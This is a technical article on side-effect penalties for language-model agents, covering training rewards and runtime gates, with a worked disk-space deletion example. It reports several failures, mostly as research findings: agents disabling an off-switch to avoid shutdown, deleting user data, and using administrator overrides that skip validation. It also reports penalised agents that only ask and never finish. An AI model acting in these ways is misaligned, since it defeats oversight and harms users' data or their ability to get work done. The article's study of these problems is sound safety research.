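# Side-effect penalties for language-model agents: in the training reward or in a runtime gate

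## What is a side-effect penalty, and where can it act on an agent?

A side-effect penalty lowers an action's score according to how much the action changes things the task did not require changing. It is also called an impact penalty, impact measure or impact regularizer. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, and researchers first tested it in the late 2010s on simulated agents moving around small grids. The penalty now matters for language-model agents, which are language models that act in a loop and can delete files, change database records or send email on a user's behalf.

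A side effect here is a change to the world that the task did not require and the user did not authorise. Some side effects are much more serious than others. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort an agent's tools by their effect on the world. A pure tool only computes from its inputs, a read tool observes the world without changing it, a write tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a destructive tool makes one that cannot be undone. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because the sender cannot take it back once the recipients have read it.

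### The agent loop and its training

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a final message. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

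Developers shape what the model proposes partly through reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. The agent attempts many tasks, and each complete attempt, from the request to the last action, is a rollout. A grader gives rollouts a numerical reward, either for the finished task or, as *SENTINEL* (2026) notes, for the steps along the way. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions from higher-scoring rollouts become more probable. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the objective as

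J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

where θ stands for the weights, τ for a rollout, R(τ) for its reward, and E for the average over the rollouts that the current model would produce. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend, typically, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) puts it, by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task.

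### Why a general penalty

A reward can also go wrong because of what it leaves out, even when the agent doesn't exploit it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagines a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the list has no natural end. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment assigns no value to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a suite of small test environments, describes explicit lists of safety constraints as labour-intensive, brittle and unlikely to generalise.

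The difficulty resembles the frame problem in classical AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes discussed in 1969: how to specify everything that an action does *not* change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that a designer who wants to rule out side effects would similarly have to consider every aspect of the environment that the agent should leave alone. In their example, an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily. Nobody can list all such effects in advance, so the proposal is to penalise change in general and let the task reward offset the penalty for changes that the task needs.

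Many changes are harmless, so treating change as bad by default needs a justification. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans start from the similar idea that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. A practical argument is that one good penalty might serve many tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot's job is painting or cleaning.

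But Lindner and colleagues describe a case where the default fails badly. An AI system runs a chemical plant, where it is rewarded for its production rate and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some possible reactions release harmless oxygen and others release poison. Because the penalty measures the quantity of change rather than the harm, it favours whichever reaction releases the least waste, even if most of that waste is toxic. Adjusting the size of the penalty does not help, because a heavy penalty shuts down the plant and a light one leaves the risk of poison.

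### The general form

Most published versions share one form:

score = task score − λ × distance from a baseline

The baseline is the point of comparison, most often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The distance measures how far the result of the agent's action is from that baseline. The penalty weight, written λ (lambda) and never negative, sets how much task score the agent loses per unit of distance. Lindner and colleagues observe that it also converts units, because a designer may measure task success and disturbance on different scales.

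A designer could prohibit side effects outright instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* why they prefer subtraction. An agent that must always be able to return to the starting state can never make an omelette, however large the reward, because nobody can unbreak an egg. Under subtraction, the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not exceed the penalty for breaking it. The formula has no concept of an intended effect. It separates intended from unintended changes only by weighing reward against penalty, so the result depends heavily on the distance and on λ.

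### Two ways to measure distance

An obvious distance is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It has a flaw that the 2018 paper sets out: once an agent has done anything irreversible, the measure is at its maximum, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, the paper's remedy, measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach, and by how much. Its building block is the reachability of a state y from a state x:

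R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ (gamma) is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over all the ways the agent could behave. With γ at 0.99, a state one step away has reachability 0.99. A state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. The distance is then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s is the current state, s′ the baseline state, S the set of all states and |S| their number, and the sum runs over every state y in S. Taking the maximum with zero discards any state that has become easier to reach, so only losses count.

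Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on a grid where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be recovered, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside, where it can. Even the second push is strictly irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The simple measure therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more, because it rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so the agent took the longer route.

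Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for an action as

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action being evaluated, and a₀ is the baseline action, which in their work means doing nothing. The index i runs over a set of auxiliary goals, each a reward function that the designer supplies alongside the real task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The bars denote absolute value, so a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. Because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, a₀), then multiply it by λ and subtract it from the task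 reward.

Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated exchange in which designers specify a reward, watch the agent make mistakes and correct the specification. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment. But wrecked equipment also interferes with many other goals, just as spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a varied set of goals will therefore tend to stay able to pursue the correct one, even if the correct one is not in the set. In their experiments the auxiliary goals were random functions with no information about the task, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The experiments ran on small grids with five possible actions, so they support the claim that preserving some abilities preserves others in worlds of that size, but are weaker evidence for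 a computer full of files. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues similarly argues that side effects matter because someone may want another task done afterwards, such as putting flowers in a vase that the agent has broken. In deterministic environments, with a do-nothing baseline, their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Relative reachability ignores increases in what an agent can do, while AUP penalises them because it uses the absolute value of the change. Turner and colleagues defend this choice with the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can do compared with doing nothing, so a measure that counts only losses gives it no reason to refrain. In their test, agents using relative reachability or a losses-only version of AUP disabled the switch, while an AUP agent that looked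 a few steps ahead did not. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with a do-nothing baseline in a later version of their relative-reachability paper. They also note that penalising gains can deter an agent from making changes that people want.

### A worked example: freeing disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent has three options. It can delete only the cache, which holds temporary files that programs can rebuild. It can delete the whole folder containing the cache, which frees more space but also destroys the user's notes. Or it can ask the user before deleting anything.

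The side-effect numbers could come from ten AUP-style auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent does nothing, so the scale is 10. Deleting the cache makes one goal unreachable, perhaps opening a large project without a slow rebuild, so its side effect is 1/10, or 0.1. Deleting the folder makes nine unreachable, including every goal that needs the notes, so its side effect is 0.9. Asking changes none of them, so its side effect is 0. The table adds task scores and shows the result for three weights.

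| Option | Task score | Side effect | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the cache | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.68 | **0.60** | −0.10 |
| B: delete the whole folder | 1.0 | 0.9 | **0.82** | 0.10 | −6.20 |
| C: ask first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Two comparisons give the weights at which the agent's choice changes. Option B beats option A when 1.0 − 0.9λ > 0.7 − 0.1λ, which simplifies to 0.3 > 0.8λ, or λ < 0.375. Option A beats option C when 0.7 − 0.1λ > 0, or λ < 7. So the agent deletes the notes at any weight below 0.375, clears the cache between 0.375 and 7, and above 7 only asks.

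An agent that asks before every trivial deletion has stopped doing useful work, even if asking looks harmless in this example. Turner and colleagues found a stricter version of this problem. In their grids, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then pursue no auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing was also 1. The score for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and at any weight λ above 1 the agent never finished. The deletion example also slightly undervalues option C, because the user's answer might authorise the larger deletion, and a score for this one step leaves out whatever the agent could do after hearing it.

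The useful range of weights, from 0.375 to 7, is wide, but its width depends on how the side effects are measured. If the distance counted every cache file as a lost document and rated option A at 0.6 instead of 0.1, option A would win only at weights between 1 and about 1.17. Suppose a designer started at a weight of 2 and lowered it in steps of 0.4. The agent would ask at 1.2 and delete the notes at 0.8, so the designer would never find a weight at which it clears the cache. Lindner and colleagues warn of this jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. They also cite an earlier argument by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely.

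Accidents roughly like this do happen. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports that an AI assistant clearing junk from a developer's computer to free up space deleted 700 gigabytes. The circumstances are not entirely clear, since Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes the loss as part of a test.

### In the reward or in front of the tool

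A designer can apply the formula at two points. One is the reward during fine-tuning, where each rollout scores R(τ) minus λ times the distance. With λ at 1, rollouts in which the agent clears the cache score 0.60 and rollouts in which it deletes the folder score 0.10, so training makes the model more likely to propose clearing the cache. Because λ acts through the model's parameters, a designer who later wants a different value has to train again. The trained model can still propose deleting the folder, perhaps in a situation unlike any in training, and if it does, the harness will run the deletion.

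The penalty can also act in a runtime gate, a component outside the model that scores a proposed action before the harness executes it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the formula this way. An agent offers several candidate actions, a group of overseers such as smaller models or simple heuristics scores each one, and the system runs the candidate with the highest value of utility minus λ times the penalty. The penalty is the AUP sum with the overseers' scores in place of the Qᵢ, and λ can change from one step to the next. The gate controls which actions run but does not change the model, which may keep proposing to delete the folder every time.

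A gate of this kind can choose only among the actions it is given. If the model proposes only option B and the gate compares it with asking, then at λ = 1 option B scores 0.10 and asking scores 0, so the gate allows option B and the notes are lost. The gate would need λ above about 1.11 to block option B, but 0.375 is enough when the model has also proposed clearing the cache.

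## How does a penalty work as part of the training reward?

Developers train an agent with a side-effect penalty in a copy of the environment, because an agent that is still learning will do some of the damage that the penalty should prevent. For the disk-space task, the copy might be an isolated virtual machine whose home folder contains a cache and some notes. The developer gives the model the same request several times, each time in a fresh copy, and lets each rollout run to its end. A grading program then scores the task by how much space the agent freed, and measures the side effect as the difference between the final state and an identical copy in which the agent did nothing. The reward is the task score minus λ times the side effect.

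The training algorithm converts these scores into advantages. An advantage is a number for how much better or worse a rollout did than some reference level. The algorithm then changes the weights θ according to

change in θ ∝ Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(τᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, π(τᵢ) is the probability that the current model produces that rollout, and ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction in which the weights must move to make it more probable. Rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The developer samples new rollouts from the changed model and repeats the cycle, often hundreds of times. The penalty affects the model only through the Aᵢ, so a great deal depends on how the algorithm calculates them.

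### A group-relative update on the disk-space task

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, describe Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as the standard method for training reasoning models. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward the agent should expect. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a small example in which four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the two correct attempts get positive advantages and the two wrong ones negative advantages. The formula is

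Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where Rᵢ is the score of attempt i. Now suppose that the agent attempts the disk-space task four times with λ at 0.5. It deletes the whole folder twice (option B), clears only the cache once (option A) and asks the user once (option C). The mean score is 0.4375 and the standard deviation about 0.256.

| Rollout | Task score | Side effect | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score minus mean | Advantage |
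|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: delete the whole folder | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| B: delete the whole folder | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| A: delete the cache | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | +0.21 | +0.83 |
| C: ask first | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.44 | −1.71 |

With a weight of 0.5, the penalised score correctly ranks clearing the cache above deleting the folder, because the weight is above the 0.375 at which the two options tie. The update still makes deleting the folder more likely. GRPO compares each rollout with the group's average, and the rollout that asked the user scored 0, which pulled the average below deletion's score of 0.55. Deletion also occurred twice, so its advantages add up to 0.88, compared with 0.83 for clearing the cache. If the model had one adjustable preference for each option, this update would move it slightly towards deletion even relative to clearing the cache.

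Garg and colleagues describe the same fault in training on maths and code, where a wrong answer can get a positive advantage because the rest of the group did worse. They expect it to be common early in training and on hard tasks, when most attempts fail. Their remedy sets a floor under the reference level:

reference level = max(minimum acceptable score, mean of the group)

With a floor of 0.6, deleting the folder would come out at −0.05, clearing the cache at +0.05 and asking at −0.60, before any division by the standard deviation. But the designer has to know where to set the floor, and in this example only values between 0.55 and 0.65 work. Setting a floor is easier for a maths answer, which is right or wrong, than for a penalised score that mixes usefulness with damage.

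A larger λ also helps. In this group, the deletion score minus the mean is 0.325 − 0.425λ, which turns negative above about 0.76. This threshold depends on the other attempts in the group. With one deletion and three questions to the user, deletion stays above the mean until λ reaches about 1.11, where its score falls to 0. Beyond that point, deletion scores less than either alternative, so it gets a negative advantage in every group that also contains an alternative. To avoid reinforcing deletion at any stage, a designer therefore needs a λ between 1.11 and 7, even though clearing the cache is already the best option from 0.375.

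At λ = 0.5 the problem may also correct itself. Asking becomes rarer with each update, so a later group might contain two deletions, which score 0.55, and two cache clearings, which score 0.65. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 for deletion and +1 for clearing the cache, and the small difference in score produces a strong correction. This works only if the model still tries clearing the cache. When all four rollouts delete the folder, they have the same score, every advantage is 0 and the group produces no update, as *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) notes about such groups. Garg and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO favours attempts the model already makes often, which increases the risk of getting stuck.

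The advantage is also imprecise in long tasks. *When to Ask, When to Answer* trains a dialogue agent with one advantage per rollout, applied to every token (word fragment) the agent generates at every turn. If a rollout contains one useful question and one redundant question, training reinforces or discourages both equally. Similarly, an agent that clears the cache correctly and then deletes an unrelated log file gets a single number for the whole sequence. Training can separate the good step from the bad one only by comparing the rollout with many others.

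### Why a penalty differs from reward shaping

Developers also add terms to a reward to speed up learning, usually by rewarding progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can change what the agent ends up doing. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away.

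Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. It leaves the best policy unchanged, a policy being the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In the notation of the course notes *Inverse RL*, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole rollout the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only a term for the last state and a term for the first. If the potential is 0 once the task has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every rollout from that state gains or loses the same amount, so their order cannot change.

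A designer might try to protect the notes this way, with a potential of 0.9 while the folder exists and 0 after its deletion. With γ at 1, an agent that deletes the folder loses 0.9 when it does so. An agent that clears only the cache loses 0.9 when the task ends and the potential drops to 0. Both totals fall by 0.9, so deleting the folder still has the highest total. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes this constant, so the extra term has no effect on the advantages. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for several older algorithms, that adding the shaping reward leads to the same updates as changing the learner's initial estimates of future reward.

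A side-effect penalty has to change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping can't do that. In the example, the best policy without the penalty is to delete the folder, and the designer adds the penalty to make another policy best. So the proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply to the penalty, which could also make an unwanted policy best, such as only ever asking.

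### Adjusting the weight during training

Choosing λ in advance means setting a price for damage before anyone has seen how the agent responds to it. In constrained training the designer sets a limit on damage instead, and the algorithm searches for the price. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from the standard formulation

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

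where π is the policy, J_R its expected task reward, J_C its expected cost and d the limit. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and correcting λ. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which applies the method to language-model agents in clinical tasks, writes the correction as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

where Ĉ is the average cost that the algorithm has just measured and η (eta) is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below.

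The average side effect in the disk-space group is 0.475. With a limit of 0.1 and a step size of 1, one correction raises λ from 0.5 to 0.875. At that weight, deletion scores 0.05 below the mean of the same four rollouts, so the next update would discourage it. If the agent later clears the cache every time, its average side effect is exactly 0.1 and λ doesn't change. If it starts asking too often, the average falls below the limit and λ decreases.

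Girgis and colleagues found a complication specific to GRPO. If the algorithm combines the task reward and penalties before dividing by the standard deviation of the result, raising one λ also changes the divisor, which alters the influence of the task reward and every other penalty. They normalise each component separately before combining them. This makes the effect of λ more predictable, but it doesn't fix the problem in the disk-space group, where deletion would still get an advantage of about +0.30 at λ = 0.5.

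The first test of the change used a grid with lava tiles and a battery, and allowed the agent to violate each constraint 1% of the time. Under the usual order of operations, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the learned weights were small. With separate normalisation, the agent used more of its allowance and the results varied less between runs. On a driving benchmark, the initial model scored 0.651 in real-world scenes. Constrained training raised this to 0.743 with the usual order and 0.774 with separate normalisation, while four versions with fixed weights scored between 0.445 and 0.623. As the score rose, the rating for progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796. The comparison included only two sets of fixed weights, so a more careful search might have found better ones.

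A limit is probably easier to explain to a user than a penalty weight, since "no more than one rollout in a hundred may delete anything outside the cache" has a plain meaning. The limit still permits that one rollout, and because it applies to an average over training tasks, the agent can exceed it on one kind of task if its rate on the others is low enough to keep the average within the limit.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

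The first experiments with AUP used grids with at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward. The side-effect score, which is hidden from the agent, compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

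Computing AUP exactly in such a world is impossible, because nobody can list every state and work out what the agent could still achieve from it. The researchers used a single auxiliary reward and learned approximations. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. From what it observed, they trained a network to compress each view of the grid into one number, and that number served as the auxiliary reward. It had no deliberate connection with green cells or with the task. For the next million steps a second network learned Q, the amount of this reward obtainable after each action. During the last 3.9 million steps the agent trained on

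task reward − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

with λ rising steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual rise matters because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it can do the task has an easy way out, which is to do nothing.

The comparison was with agents that learned by the same algorithm, PPO, from the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
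|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | somewhat higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A simpler penalty, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in the task of removing red cells and the task with more green patterns, but the agent got less reward. The simpler penalty failed where new cells appeared at random. The world there changed whatever the agent did, and the agent usually wandered around without getting any reward. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it doesn't penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

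The results are encouraging but uneven. A separate set of runs on the first task in the table left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The agent became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers because more had helped on the small grids. The agent also learned faster once the penalty was on. The researchers suggested that the penalty might be acting partly as a shaping reward, but they did not test this. The main comparison evaluated agents in the environments where they had trained.

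AUP in SafeLife penalizes each action separately, whereas GRPO as described above assigns a single number to a whole rollout. AUP also needs a do-nothing action and a reliable Q-value estimate at every step. Training for language-model agents has mostly used rewards based on checks for particular kinds of bad behavior instead.

### Rewards for safer tool use

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score complete rollouts against a rubric, a checklist written for the individual task. The rubric has four parts, which cover the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the final reply and helpfulness. Each part consists of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Programs check all of them except one, a judgement about whether the agent refused, which needs a language model. If the agent satisfies a weighted share p of the criteria in a part, that part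 scores 2p − 1, so complete failure gives −1 and complete success gives 1. The reward is the weighted average of the four parts:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where rᵢ is the score of part i and wᵢ its weight. Rollouts that run out of length before finishing get −0.5. A further 0.6 comes off if the agent leaves its final reasoning empty, a precaution in case the model tries to reach a safe score by skipping its reasoning.

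The training set had 2,353 simulated tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful requests, 235 were sensitive and 118 were harmless. GRPO used eight rollouts per task. Loye and colleagues averaged the risk scores from four safety benchmarks. Training with RUBAS lowered the average for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. A cruder reward that checked only for refusals and permitted tools lowered the risk to 24.2%. Another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost its ability to call tools when trained with the cruder reward. It kept that ability with RUBAS, but its risk fell only from 37.1% to 28.2%.

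Removing only the part of the rubric on the final reply lowered the safety score by 12.0 points, and removing only the part on the choice of tools lowered it by 5.7. Removing only the part on arguments raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered tool-call accuracy by 3.8. An agent can look safer partly because it gets less done, so the safety score alone is not enough to judge it.

One RUBAS test case resembles the disk-space task. A user asks the agent to clear unnecessary files without saying which ones. Most of the comparison models delete files despite the possible loss, whereas the model trained with RUBAS asks for confirmation. A single case is weak evidence, but it shows the reward producing the intended behaviour on an ambiguous request. RUBAS is related to the general side-effect penalty but doesn't measure distance from a baseline. It also depends on GPT-5.1 writing suitable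 criteria for every training task, although the general penalty was meant to make such lists unnecessary.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower fault, in which an agent picks a more powerful tool than the task needs. Its benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. The ordinary tools return a temporary error the first time, so the agent must choose between trying again and using a more powerful tool. In one scenario, an agent has to change a setting on a test system and immediately uses an administrator override that skips validation. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool while ordinary ones remained untried in 64.9% of scenarios. Among the eleven models tested, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

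Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. One such method cut the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a bad request and choosing a modest tool for a good one appear to be separate skills. So Yang and colleagues wrote a reward for the second:

| What the agent did | Base reward |
|---|---|
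| Completed the task with ordinary tools only | 1 |
| Tried every ordinary tool before using a powerful one | 0.3 |
| Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | −1 |
| Anything else, such as failing with ordinary tools | 0.1 |

The reward also includes a small adjustment for length and efficiency, between −0.6 and +0.1. Even with the largest adjustments, premature escalation scores at most −0.9 and every other outcome scores at least −0.5. In a group with more than one kind of outcome, premature escalation is therefore more likely than any other outcome to score below the mean, and if only one rollout in the group escalates prematurely, its advantage is always negative. In the disk-space example, a λ above 1.11 has a similar effect, because deleting the folder then scores lower than asking. The drawback is that the reward does not depend on actual damage, so an administrator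 tool that changes only one setting incurs the same penalty as one that disrupts the whole system.

The model first learned to imitate 1,994 example rollouts and then trained with GRPO on 1,199 new tasks, in groups of eight. When Yang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage for one of the models, it found no successful rollouts and its reward fell to nearly zero. The two stages together reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-powerful tool use from 64.9% to 27.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it designed for longer reasoning ended at 18.9%. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The improvements in tool choice are large, but the best model still chose an over-powerful tool in almost one scenario in five. The test scenarios also followed the same design as the training ones, so the results don't show whether the improvements transfer to unfamiliar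 tools.

### A penalty stated only in the prompt

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) also report a harm penalty for language-model agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, but they described the penalty in the agents' instructions and did not train the model. Their result therefore concerns how a model behaves when it is told about a penalty.

In their benchmark, two copies of a model work as engineers on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One of them needs a change to a file that the other owns. Such changes should go through a reviewer, but the reviewer has become unavailable. The owner often makes the change anyway, as a favour. In "trap tasks", the obvious version of the change breaks a service belonging to an absent team, but a safe version exists. For instance, the owner might break the service by raising a limit for everyone, when they could safely add a separate limit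 for the colleague who asked.

Under the normal instructions, an agent earned 10 points for each test its own work passed. The penalty instructions added that both agents would lose 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team, and the agents saw a record of the points lost so far before each new task. Each version was tested on GPT-6-Luna in 20 runs of 10 trap tasks. With the penalty, the share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

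As counts out of 200 tasks, harmful favours fell from 68 to 34 and harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. Most of the improvement therefore came from safer help, though total help declined. In one matched pair of tasks, the owner originally widened a shared text-formatting function for every program that used it. With the penalty, it added an optional width and kept the old width as the default. The penalty also had a drawback. In another pair, the owner originally did a harmless favour, but with the penalty it approved the proposal and never made the change.

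The agents could see from the penalty record that something had broken, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that information from the threat of losing points. Information alone worked about as well. When Choudhury and colleagues dropped the penalty and reported which edits had caused which failures, harm fell to 20.7% of favours and the share of tasks with a favour rose to 87.0%. We can infer little from this about how much a trained penalty would achieve, but it does show that the model could already find the safer changes. GRPO can reinforce such changes only if they appear in some of a group's rollouts.

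## How does a penalty work as a check on each proposed action?

A runtime gate checks each action the model proposes before the harness executes it. In the disk-space task, the model might propose a shell command that deletes the folder containing the cache. The harness passes the gate this command, the user's request and the task history. The gate estimates what the command would change and converts the estimate into a score. Based on the score, it can allow the command, block it, substitute another one or refer it to the user. If the gate blocks the command, the harness typically tells the model, which then proposes something else.

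The estimate can come from a fixed list of dangerous commands, from a second model that predicts the result, or from a trial run in an isolated copy. *POLAR* (2026) instead checks a proposed sequence of tool calls against a description of the current state, without simulating the state that would follow.

A gate that refers risky actions to someone can be very simple. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that had done their work correctly and were then falsely accused of making a mistake. Many undid or deleted good work in response. One remedy was a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. It reduced this kind of over-correction by about 72%, but the agents still often confessed to mistakes they had not made, since the gate changed which actions ran without making the model less suggestible.

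### A threshold or the best candidate

The simplest decision rule blocks any action whose side effect exceeds a fixed limit. Another rule scores several candidate actions and runs the best one. Suppose λ, the weight on the side effect, is 0.5, and the model proposes only two actions, deleting the whole folder and asking the user. Deletion scores 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and asking scores 0, so the scoring rule deletes the folder and the notes in it. A fixed limit of 0.5 would block the deletion, because its side effect is 0.9.

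The threshold protects the notes here because it ignores the action's benefit, but this is a weakness in other cases. A gate that measures distance from doing nothing will also block the deletion when the user has asked for it. It will also allow a pointless action with a side effect of 0.4, whereas the candidate rule would score that action at −0.2 and choose asking instead. The candidate rule works best when the model also proposes clearing the cache, which scores 0.65 and is chosen. A threshold gate that receives one command at a time cannot choose a milder option, although it can have the model try again.

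Someone has to choose the limit. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, set theirs from rollouts that they know to be safe. Their gate gives every proposed action a risk score and passes, holds or blocks it. To set the limit for a hold, they note the highest score in each safe rollout and sort these scores from lowest to highest. With n rollouts and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the limit is the score in position

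k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 safe rollouts and a tolerated rate of 5%, k is 95, so about five of the 99 would have triggered a hold. The method controls how often the gate interrupts harmless work, but not how much damage the gate lets through.

The calibration also depends on where the safe rollouts came from. On the benchmark that supplied them, DreamGuard raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe rollouts and caught 96.3% of unsafe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same limits, it raised false alarms in 9.8% to 29.4% of safe rollouts and missed roughly a quarter of the unsafe ones. DreamGuard is faster than gates that use a language model to predict consequences, taking about 25 milliseconds per call. *SafePred* (2026), one such gate, took between 7 and 19 seconds per call in the same comparison.

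### Calibrated Collective Oversight

The candidate rule needs a value for λ, and Overman and Bayati let the gate find one while the agent is working. They call their method Calibrated Collective Oversight. Its penalty is the AUP sum with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models, in place of the Q-values:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ(s, a) is the score overseer i gives action a in state s, and a₀ is the baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The overseers don't have to agree on which action is best, because the penalty depends only on how far each overseer's score for the action is from its score for the baseline. As in AUP, increases and decreases both count, so an action that every overseer rates far above the baseline also gets a large penalty.

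The gate runs the candidate with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a)

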